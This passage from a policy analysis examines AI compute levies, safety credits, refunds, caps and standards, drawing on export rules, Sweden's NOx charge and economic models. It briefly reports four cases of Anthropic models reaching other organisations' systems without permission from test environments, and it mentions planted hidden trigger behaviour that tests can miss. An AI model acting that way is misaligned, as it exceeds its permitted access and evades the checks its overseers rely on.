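The shortage affected running models for customers more than training them, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. After releasing its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, the lab Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the service was slow. The shortage also encouraged labs to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because other companies could then run the models on their own chips.

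### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit Chinese companies' renting of computing power from foreign data centres. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. Operators that already provide such services need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

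Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power and prefers foreign providers. Sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign access. Its next flagship could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

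These delays have causes besides the rule. American labs have made it harder for rivals to train models on their models' answers (distillation). In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said these safeguards would affect intermediate releases first, while limits on remote computing would matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models. In testimony in April 2026, he said a shortage of capital also constrains Chinese labs. A levy on American labs would reproduce neither the distillation safeguards nor the capital shortage.

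Chinese chips are an alternative, but Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. The restrictions give Chinese labs a reason to adapt anyway. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. A long-lasting levy could similarly become less effective as labs found untaxed substitutes.

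### What this says about safety spending

The evidence suggests that scarcer, more expensive compute can slow some labs and make them more efficient, but it doesn't show whether those labs spent more or less on safety. VOA and The Business Times report on chips and release dates, not safety budgets, and a delayed model isn't necessarily safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research. But these companies were not AI labs, and the finding doesn't separate safety from other research.

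Even good data on Chinese labs' safety spending would be hard to apply to a levy, because the export restrictions aren't a tax. A taxed lab can buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for, whereas a lab without a licence may be unable to buy more at any legal price. The extra money Chinese buyers pay goes to traders, not to a government that could spend it on safety. The restrictions also don't distinguish between safety and capability work, so they resemble a compute levy at best and provide almost no evidence about a capability levy.

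Safety practice also depends on factors such as Chinese regulation, customers' demands, each lab's own views and whether the lab publishes its weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor every use or withdraw it. If expensive compute leads a lab to publish weights, its safety work may have to shift from monitoring to testing before release, whatever happens to its total safety budget.

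The November rule could still allow a better test. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Researchers could give the same safety tests to models that these two labs and the other developers released before and after the rule. If the two groups' results diverged, that would be some evidence about the effect of scarcer compute, unless their access to distillation or their release policies had also changed differently over the same period.

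### Moving data centres abroad

A lab that pays the levy can also move its computing abroad. If compute costs 6 percent more there, a 3 percent levy gives the lab no reason to move, but a 10 percent levy makes foreign compute cheaper. Existing contracts would delay the move, but new data centres could be built abroad from the start. Training is probably easier to move than customer service workloads, because no customer is waiting for a response. A high levy might therefore send capability work abroad instead of discouraging it.

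The November rule may even have made moving easier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia after the rule, and this spare capacity could lower rents there. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. But Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four of those countries, so the spare capacity may not last.

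President Trump's November 2026 threat to tax American companies that build AI data centres abroad could discourage such moves. According to AP, he said China would otherwise take over the data centres and admitted he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. TechRadar's *We're going to keep it all in this country* reports that he singled out Google's $15 billion investment in Finland, and that Meta and Anthropic plan to expand in Canada.

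Nobody can calculate the effect of this threat, because it has no rate, tax base or legislation. If the tax on building abroad cost labs at least as much as they would save by avoiding a domestic levy, they would have little reason to build there. But a tax only on building would leave them free to rent from foreign owners. It would also apply to data centres built abroad for other reasons, such as keeping customers' data in their own country.

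A levy on companies would be harder to avoid than a levy on data centres. If an American lab owed the levy on all the compute it used worldwide, moving a training run to Finland would not reduce what it owed. A levy on data centres in the United States would miss that run, but it would reach a Chinese lab that rented American capacity, which the November rule still allows. To cover both cases, a government would need to tax by company and by location, with a credit to avoid taxing the same compute twice.

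### Charging for access to the home market

A government could reach foreign labs by making the levy a condition of selling to its residents. For example, a foreign lab might spend $2 billion a year on compute and get 30 percent of its revenue and $150 million of its profit from customers in the taxing country. A 10 percent charge on all its compute would cost $200 million, so the lab would be better off leaving that market. If the charge applied to only 30 percent of its compute, it would cost $60 million and the lab would stay. But each extra dollar of compute would then add 3 cents of tax instead of 10, which weakens the lab's incentive to change its research.

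The charge would therefore work best in large markets that a lab can't do without. It would work poorly for labs that publish their weights, because they give their models away and have no sales to tax. Officials could charge the companies that run the model for customers, but businesses could still run it on their own machines.

Taxes that apply at the border often include refunds for exporters so that they can compete abroad. A levy meant to reduce the risk of disaster should not include these refunds, because a dangerous model is no safer when its customers live in another country, and refunds would restore the incentive to build it.

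Collecting the charge would require records from other countries. Under the November rule, chip sellers must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, officials presume the seller knows of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Similar checks could help trace taxable compute, but they would not reveal whether a lab used it for capability or safety.

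### Joint levies

Countries could instead agree on a minimum levy. An agreement among the United States, Canada and European countries would reduce the incentive to move data centres between them, even if China stayed out. Including China would bring the result closer to Gan's common rule, but each government would be tempted to cheat by secretly returning the money to its labs as a subsidy. Partners would have to check how much capability research the labs did as well as how much tax they paid.

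Gan's work on agreements between countries gives some idea of how difficult that would be, although it studies pauses, not levies. If only the leading country pauses for 12 months, the global risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If both pause, it falls to 27 percent. The main benefit of a joint pause is that it can last longer, because the follower isn't catching up. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent if the danger ends everywhere when one country reaches the final level. Otherwise, the risk is still 79 percent.

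With the payoffs Gan assumes, monitoring that has a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so cheating produces results faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than 6 if it began two years later. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. Committing both countries to the same amount of safety research extends this to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable to each.

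## Tying the levy to safety work

Under a plain levy, each lab decides how to respond. A government can also reward safety directly by exempting compute used for safety work, giving a credit for safety research, charging less for models that pass safety tests, or returning the revenue to labs according to a measure of safety. All four designs require officials to verify information that labs would profit from misreporting.

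### Exempting safety compute

Exempting safety compute turns a compute levy into a capability levy. In the earlier two-lab contest with a moderate safety-performance tradeoff (θ = 1), a 100 percent capability levy lowered the chance of disaster from 16.7 to 14.2 percent.

Officials must know what each lab used its chips for. Gan notes that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. For example, a lab could train a model to follow instructions more reliably and call that safety work. The model may cause fewer accidents, but customers will also pay more for it.

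Suppose each lab in the contest relabels half its capability compute as safety compute. The levy then has the same effect as a 50 percent levy with honest reporting, and the risk falls only to 15.2 percent. Actual safety compute falls by 8 percent, while reported safety compute rises by 26 percent.

Relabelling capability compute as safety work does less damage if a lab can hide only a fixed amount. The lab then saves some tax but still pays the full rate on each extra unit of capability compute. Limiting the exemption, for example to a tenth of a lab's compute, would have a similar effect. But a lab that had reached the limit would get no further tax relief for doing more safety work.

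Audits can make relabelling unprofitable if the penalty is high enough. If auditors catch one false claim in five, the penalty has to be at least four times the unpaid tax, in addition to the tax itself. Officials could also tax all work that serves both safety and capabilities, but that would discourage safety research that also makes models more useful.

### A credit for safety research

A credit covers part of what a lab spends on safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a 25 percent credit that would expire after ten years. To qualify, a lab would have to spend more on safety than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of its models.

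The proposal is unclear about how much the credit is worth. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The developer's tax-exempt income is $10 million, which saves it $2.1 million at a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, or about 5 percent of the research spending. An ordinary 25 percent credit would instead save it $10 million.

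The requirement to spend more each year also causes problems. If the credit covers only the increase over the previous year, an extra dollar of spending earns 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so a lab whose spending keeps growing loses 25 cents of credit the next year. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the net reward is less than 2 cents. If the credit instead covers all safety spending once a lab passes the baseline, most of the money pays for work the lab was already doing. A lab could also pass the baseline by relabelling slightly more of its work as safety each year.

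ARI's list of eight research areas makes relabelling easier because it includes data privacy and effective interaction between people and AI, which overlap with ordinary product development. If a government combined a 25 percent credit with an exemption from a 10 percent levy, a lab would gain 35 cents from each dollar it relabelled, instead of 10 cents from the exemption alone.

A credit that, like Alberta's, only reduces corporate tax would favour profitable companies such as Alphabet over loss-making labs. Haykel suggests that those labs could receive the credit in cash or sell it.

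Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), want to combine a safety research credit with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. Unsafe developers would have to repay tax benefits, and the money would fund public safety research. The credit appeals to them because it would make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This matters if a levy would hold back only American labs. An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also proposed penalties that escalate when developers don't comply.

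To deal with false claims, Arbel would require detailed records of safety work and draw on the tax agency's experience with research credits. One model is the American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, according to TaxProf Blog. But the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug qualifies before the company claims that credit, and no agency makes that decision for AI safety research.

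A credit also encourages labs to buy more compute. With a 25 percent credit, safety compute costs 75 where capability compute costs 100. A 33 percent capability levy gives the same price ratio, so the credit equals that levy plus a 25 percent discount on all compute. The table compares the credit and the levy in the two-lab contest, assuming labs report honestly.

| Safety-performance tradeoff, θ | Risk, no policy | Risk, 25% safety credit | Risk, 33% capability levy |
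|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

The credit does better than the levy when the tradeoff is weak and worse when it is strong. At θ = 1, the credit raises safety compute by 26 percent, but also capability compute by 9 percent, because a safer lab is more likely to survive to collect the prize.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), an early study of rewards and penalties by Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, found a similar side effect. It modelled developers that imitate whichever strategy has the highest payoff. Penalties could slow unsafe developers but also suppress useful innovation. In several scenarios, rewards for safe developers sped up development while keeping it safe. That extra speed may be unwelcome if faster progress is dangerous in itself,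 as it is in Gan's model.

### Lower rates for models that pass tests

A government could instead reward results. Relabelling wouldn't help a lab then, because calling capability research "safety" doesn't make a model pass a test.

Suppose a lab owes a levy of $1 billion, or half that if its model passes a safety test. A lab that could pass by spending $300 million would do so. A lab that needed to spend $700 million would pay the full levy, and a lab whose model already passed would save $500 million without doing anything new. A rate that falls gradually as test results improve would give all three a reason to make further progress.

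Officials would have to check that the test measures the danger they care about and that the lab sells the same model it submitted. A lab could pass by training the model on similar tests or by adding safeguards that it later removes. Some dangers may not appear in a test. A test would miss the hidden behaviour planted in Canale's experiments, for example, unless it happened to include the trigger.

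The customer incentives that Arbel describes would also depend on tests. Buyers would receive a credit for AI products certified as reliable, for example in protecting data or reducing bias. Such certificates would mainly improve the kinds of safety that customers notice.

The audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence could provide some of the information needed to grant a lower rate. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

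An auditor could test a lab's monitoring, for example by planting a problem and seeing whether the lab finds it. It could also review how the lab responded to past incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models, working from test environments, got into other organisations' systems without permission. Logs could show whether Anthropic had fixed the cause.

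These audits are not yet a suitable basis for a tax. The accord sets no technical standards for what auditors must test and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two labs could therefore pass very different audits. If a pass were worth $500 million, a lab would have a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor.

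The accord doesn't ask auditors to check how labs divide their compute either. They could if labs gave them compute records and a shared definition of safety work. Those checks would support an exemption or a credit, although mixed research would still require hard judgments.

### Sweden's refunded charge

Since 1992, Sweden has taxed large plants that produce heat or electricity for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit. These gases damage health and acidify lakes. The government returns almost all the revenue to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

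The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram until 2008 and has been 50 since. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the yearly report on the charge, covers 288 plants. In 2024 they owed 573 million kronor, and the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. The table applies these rates to three invented plants that each produce 100,000 megawatt-hours.

| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Charge (kronor) | Refund (kronor) | Net result (kronor) |
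|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 kg | 500,000 | 861,000 | +361,000 |
| 0.176 kg (the 2024 average) | 880,000 | 861,000 | −19,000 |
| 0.30 kg | 1,500,000 | 861,000 | −639,000 |

Each plant saves 50 kronor for each kilogram it cuts from its emissions, almost as it would under an ordinary tax, but the industry as a whole pays very little. Sweden could therefore set a high rate without driving production to smaller plants outside the system.

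*Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent in the charge's first three years. By 2024 they were about 57 percent below their original level, though they had hardly fallen since the early 2010s. Total emissions fell less, because the plants produced more energy and Sweden extended the charge to smaller plants.

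The charge probably caused much of the early improvement. Sweden had already set limits for individual plants in 1988, but most plants went well below those limits once they had to pay. About a third of the reductions from 1992 to 1996 cost little or nothing, because operators only had to adjust how they burned fuel. France introduced a similar charge in 1990 at about 1 percent of the Swedish rate and without continuous measurement, and researchers found no effect on emissions. The evidence that the Swedish charge led plants to adopt new equipment is weaker. *Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (2014) found that larger savings on the charge made plants more likely to adopt exhaust-cleaning equipment, but not other technologies.

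Accurate measurement was essential and made up about a fifth of the policy's total cost. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) explains that a plant without valid measurements pays as if it emitted 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel. That is roughly five times the average plant's rate, so operators have good reason to measure. A levy on labs could copy this rule by treating all compute as capability compute unless the lab proved otherwise.

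### Refunding a levy to labs

Officials can compare Sweden's plants because they all produce useful energy. Labs have no similar output that officials could base a refund on without side effects. For example, a refund based on the number of customers would reward labs for popular models whether or not those models were safe.

The refund also weakens the incentive more for larger companies. When a company pays one krona more, it gets part of that krona back because the total to be refunded is larger. Sterner shows that the incentive to cut emissions is therefore the charge multiplied by one minus the company's share of output. The largest owner in Sweden never had more than 12 percent of output, so it still faced at least 88 percent of the charge. With three equal labs, each would face only 67 percent of a levy refunded this way.

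A government could tax capability compute and return the money to labs in proportion to their safety compute. Suppose three identical labs each use 94 units of research compute for capability and 6 for safety, similar to Anthropic's reported shares. A 10 percent levy collects 9.4 units from each lab, or 1.57 for every unit of safety compute. If one lab adds a small amount of safety compute, its refund rises by about 1.04 times what that compute costs. Labs would therefore expand their safety work, or whatever they could label as safety, until the refund for adding more no longer covered the whole cost.

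The next table compares this refund with the other designs in the two-lab contest at θ = 1.

| Policy | Risk, honest reporting | Risk, half of capability compute relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 25% safety credit | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| 100% capability levy, no refund | 14.2% | 15.2% |
| 100% capability levy, refund by safety compute | 13.9% | 15.5% |

If labs report honestly, the refund works slightly better than a plain levy and raises safety compute by 23 percent instead of cutting it. The refund works slightly worse than a plain levy if labs relabel compute, because relabelling lets a lab avoid the levy and claim a larger refund.

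Refunds may also discourage labs from sharing safety methods. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show that when a Swedish plant helps another reduce emissions, it shrinks the total from which its own refund is paid. In the AI version, a lab that helped a rival do more safety work would lose part of its refund to that rival. ARI's requirement to publish findings would be a useful condition, though labs could still withhold practical know-how.

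Another risk is that the companies paying the levy could cooperate. If they all adopt an improvement together, none gains an advantage over the others, so Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner conclude that companies acting as a group would have no more incentive to improve than they would without a charge. Sweden had little reason to worry about this with 205 operators, but a handful of labs could coordinate much more easily.

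A government could avoid these problems by spending the revenue outside the labs. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Universities and public institutes would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety work, but they would need access to advanced models and enough compute to study them.

### When labs use extra safety to race

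Even genuine safety work may reduce risk less than officials expect. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a safer lab has less reason to delay, so it puts more of its compute into capability research. The table shows the results when a rule sets every lab's safety share.

| Required safety share of compute | Capability research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
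| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

Gan's figures imply that a 25 percent safety share would have lowered the risk to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Combining the same safety share with a common limit on research would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

The model probably overstates this response because the labs' payoffs leave out customer revenue, which real labs need. At a 25 percent safety share, the modeled labs put all their remaining compute into capability research and serve no customers. A capability levy would also make the faster race more expensive, but a safety credit alone would not.

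The effect of extra safety compute also depends on where it comes from. In Gan's model of a single lab, taking it from customers leaves the date of each new capability unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows progress and gives safety research more time. Neither source is always better, because a delay also postpones the benefits of stronger AI models. Taking the compute from customers, with more of it early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent and reduces the services customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5 percent. Early safety research is especially valuable because its findings protect every later AI model, which suggests that a safety credit should start high and fall over time.

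### A levy or a cap

A cap limits how much compute labs may use for capability research, whereas a levy sets a price and lets labs choose the amount. If officials knew exactly how labs would respond, the two could produce the same result. In the two-lab contest, capping capability compute at the level a 100 percent levy would produce leads to the same 14.2 percent risk and the same safety compute as the levy, but the labs keep the money they would have paid in tax.

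The choice between a tax and a cap matters when officials are uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a tax works better when each additional unit does about the same harm, and a cap works better when that harm rises steeply.

Suppose officials expect the first unit of research compute to be worth 100 to labs, and each further unit to be worth 1 less. Labs would use 60 units under either a levy of 40 per unit or a cap of 60 units. But if the first unit is actually worth 90, labs would use 50 units under the levy, and if it is worth 110, they would use 70. They would still use 60 under the cap in both cases. The table shows how much worse each result is than the best possible one.

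| Harm from one more unit | Loss under the levy | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 at 60 units, rising by 4 with each unit | 160 | 10 |

Gan's scenario resembles the second row in one respect, because three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which racing labs cross in about three months. If that is realistic, a cap is the safer choice.

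A cap doesn't solve the problem of relabelling. In the example, if the starting value is 110, labs at the cap would gain 50 by passing off one more unit of capability research as safety work, compared with the 40 they would save under the levy. Under a cap, labs are most tempted to relabel when they are most eager to race.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, wants to delay AI far more capable than people until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option, in which the government would require labs to reserve minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and for safety research, leaving only the rest for capability research. A customer minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause, because any compute that customers didn't use would have to stay idle.

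Proposals from inside the industry are less specific. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for labs and governments to slow or pause development together, according to Quartz (2026). In July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined more than 1,200 employees of leading labs in asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei would use the time gained for safety research, according to Gan. The Institute for Progress, which assessed the employees' statement, recommends that the United States and China prepare ways to verify any limits.

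A levy has a practical advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, while most other laws can need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. A levy could also work like a cap by charging a low rate up to a set amount of research compute and a very high rate beyond it.

### Minimum safety standards

A standard requires every model to reach a set level of safety but, unlike a levy, gives labs no reason to exceed it. It can also lead labs to hide improvements if they expect officials to respond by tightening the standard, a risk that Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner describe for pollution limits.

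A weak standard can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue.

To illustrate the result, suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, split equally between the two companies. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the paper, the companies bargain over the split, but a fixed split is enough to show the effect.

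| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the developer's model, 1.2 for the specialist's product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the specialist has to meet a standard, the developer can stop investing in safety and leave the work to the specialist. In this example, any standard between 0.75 and 1 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Standards for both companies prevent this, and at the right levels they make both companies more profitable.

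The same problem could affect a levy that charged less for safe products. If only the companies that adapt models received the lower rate, developers might leave more of the safety work to them. Tsoy similarly finds that a subsidy must reach the company whose investment determines final safety. Companies that adapt models also can't easily fix dangers that arise while a lab is training or testing a model, so a lower rate meant to prevent catastrophes would have to depend on what the lab does.

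## Weighing the effect on welfare

A tax that makes a disaster less likely can still do more harm than good, for example by delaying useful technology. To judge the tax, a government has to weigh the change in disaster risk, the delay in benefits, the prices customers pay, the labs' profits, and the revenue and how it is used.

### What to count

The next table lists some of these items for a 100 percent capability levy in the main two-lab contest (θ = 1). The prize is worth $100 billion, and a disaster would cost each lab the same amount.

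| Both labs together | No levy | 100% capability levy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Spending on compute, before tax | $20.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Levy paid | 0 | $6.0 billion |
| Labs' expected payoff, after tax | $29 billion | $36 billion |
| Performance of each model (no levy = 100) | 100 | 78 |

The labs are better off even though they pay the levy. Much of their capability work only raised one lab's chance of winning the prize by lowering the other's, so both save money when both do less of it. They are also less likely to suffer a disaster. But this result depends on the prize keeping its value. If customers paid less for models that were 22 percent weaker, the labs' profits could fall.

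The $6 billion of revenue is a transfer from the labs to the government, not a loss to society. A price rise that passes the tax on to customers is also a transfer. Society loses the value of the sales that no longer happen and the benefits it misses while better models are delayed.

To compare these losses with a change in risk, officials need to put a price on risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding one percentage point of mortality risk is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the annual economic output per person of about $85,000, but it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more.

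### Why the labs' joint interest is not society's

If labs could agree on a common pace, they would go much more slowly than they do in a race. That pace maximises the labs' combined value, which excludes most of the harm a disaster would do to other people and most of the benefit to customers from better AI.

This illustration assumes, as before, that three labs and the prize for being first are together worth $3 trillion. A month's delay costs the labs 0.25 percent of that. It also assumes that advanced AI would raise the incomes of 340 million Americans by 10 percent, or $8,500 a year each.

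| | Three labs | Americans, if a disaster kills everyone | Americans, if it kills 1% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one point less disaster risk | $30 billion | $34 trillion | $340 billion |
| Cost of one month's delay | $7.5 billion | $240 billion | $240 billion |
| Longest delay worth accepting for one point | 4 months | Almost 12 years | 6 weeks |

Labs acting together would move at the same speed whether a disaster would kill everyone or one person in a hundred, because either disaster would wipe out the labs' value. For the public, that speed would be too fast in the first case and too slow in the second.

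In Gan's model of three racing labs, the first months of delay reduce risk the most. The best common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent, or 2.3 percentage points per month of delay. Slowing further to the coordinated pace would add another 39 months of delay and lower the risk by about one point per month. A public that highly valued early access to AI might want the first year of delay but not the rest.

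Lab leaders' support for slowing down is weak evidence that a particular slowdown would serve the public. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's September 2026 call for slower capability development. These leaders may be sincere, but rivals who agree to develop less can also save money, and they could charge more if they also agreed to limit sales.

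### Setting the tax equal to the harm

The standard rule for an externality, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is to tax each unit of an activity at the value of the harm it does to others. A company then produces another unit only if buyers value it at more than its production cost plus that harm.

The rule assumes that companies compete. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist already sells too little, because selling more would lower its price. A tax equal to the harm reduces those sales further. Menzilcioglu (2025), in *Taxing Carbon, Not Competition*, explains that the ideal policy would combine a subsidy that raises output to the competitive level with a tax for the harm. If the government has only the tax, the best rate is

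harm to others − (price − extra revenue from selling one more unit).

Suppose the first unit of an AI service is worth 100 to buyers and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Each unit costs 20 to supply and causes 50 in harm to others. The net benefit is the value to buyers minus production costs and harm. Tax payments cancel out.

| Tax per unit | Units sold, competition | Net benefit, competition | Units sold, monopoly | Net benefit, monopoly |
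|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −800 | 40 | 400 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 450 |
| 50 | 30 | 450 | 15 | 337.5 |

The best output is 30 units in both markets. A competitive industry needs a tax of 50 to reach it, but a monopolist needs a tax of only 20. At 30 units, the monopolist's price is 70 and one more sale would add 40 to its revenue. The formula subtracts this gap of 30 from the harm of 50, which gives 20. Taxing the monopolist at the full 50 is worse for welfare than not taxing it at all.

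Menzilcioglu similarly finds that in five carbon-intensive American industries, a carbon tax that ignores market power does more damage than no tax. Applying a rate designed for companies with market power to a competitive industry does even more damage, because the rate can turn into a subsidy that makes the industry pollute more.

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, in *Market-based emissions regulation and industry dynamics*, studied American cement makers, who have market power and also face imports. When a tonne of carbon did $45 of harm, the best tax was $15 inland and $5 on the coast, according to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* Inland producers face almost no foreign competition, so market power explains most of the gap between $15 and $45. On the coast, a matching tax on imports raised the best rate to $25.

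Other economists have argued that the correction for market power is usually small. Oates and Strassmann wrote in 1984 that the gains from taxing pollution are probably much larger than the losses from market power. Their view fits a severe AI disaster better than Buchanan's does, because the correction depends on the price of the service, while the harm could be many times that price.

The best tax can also exceed the harm. Simpson (1995), in *Optimal pollution taxation in a Cournot duopoly*, showed that this can happen when two firms have different costs, because the tax may shift production to the more efficient one. Menzilcioglu describes the same possibility in industries with too many firms, where a higher tax can drive some out. Both arguments could apply to AI labs, though a more efficient lab isn't necessarily safer.

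### Too much research and too few sales

Buchanan's argument concerns what labs sell, but much of the danger comes from their research, and a lab can sell too little while doing too much research. Anthropic charges customers far more than it costs to serve them, which may be a sign of market power. In Gan's model, racing labs do far more capability research than they would if they coordinated.

Market power in sales is a reason to set a tax below the harm, while the race is a reason to tax research above the harm, since the tax also has to offset the reward for being first. A compute levy applies one rate to both activities, so it discourages sales that may already be too low, whereas a capability levy leaves sales untaxed. The case against taxing sales is weaker while chips are scarce, though, because serving another customer then uses compute that the lab could have used for something else.

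Recent economic models of AI under monopoly mostly concern sales. In Jackson and Kanik (2026), *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a monopolist supplies less AI than competing firms would, which slows AI's spread through the economy. Total output is lower, but the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall less. A tax on part of the monopolist's profit doesn't change how much AI it supplies, because the most profitable amount stays the same. A cap that holds the price at the competitive level would increase supply.

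*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) considers a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist charges an access fee and a fee for each use. High usage fees raise local companies' costs, and high access fees keep some companies from starting up. If the country's government caps one fee, the monopolist earns more from the other. A U.S. levy could add to these harms abroad, because foreign customers would pay part of it while the American government kept the revenue.

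Firooz (2026) even finds that a subsidy of about 3 percent of the revenue of companies that adopt AI would maximise welfare. That figure balances higher productivity against higher markups. These three papers help to estimate the economic losses from a levy, but they can't show whether it is worthwhile because they don't weigh disaster risk against the spread of AI.

### Slowing a risky technology

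*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may cause a disaster. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come, so gradual adoption is best.

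In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using it cannot switch away from it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come.

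Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman derive a tax on using the new technology that would correct this. As a share of a sector's output, it is

μλη(δ − γ)/(ρ − *g*).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if the technology is disastrous, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The yearly damage is δ times the sector's output, and the company bears damage equal to γ times that output. The discount rate is ρ, and *g* is the technology's growth rate.

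If δ is 3, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 4 percent, the tax under the slower growth rate starts at 54 percent of output and falls to 23 percent after 20 years without a disaster. Under the faster growth rate, it starts at 375 percent. The formula is therefore very sensitive to the growth rate, especially when growth is close to the discount rate, and nobody can forecast growth rates well.

The model assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that waiting would be less valuable if people learned mainly by using the technology. The tax also applies to using a technology, not to inventing a stronger one, so the result supports slower deployment more directly than it supports a capability levy.

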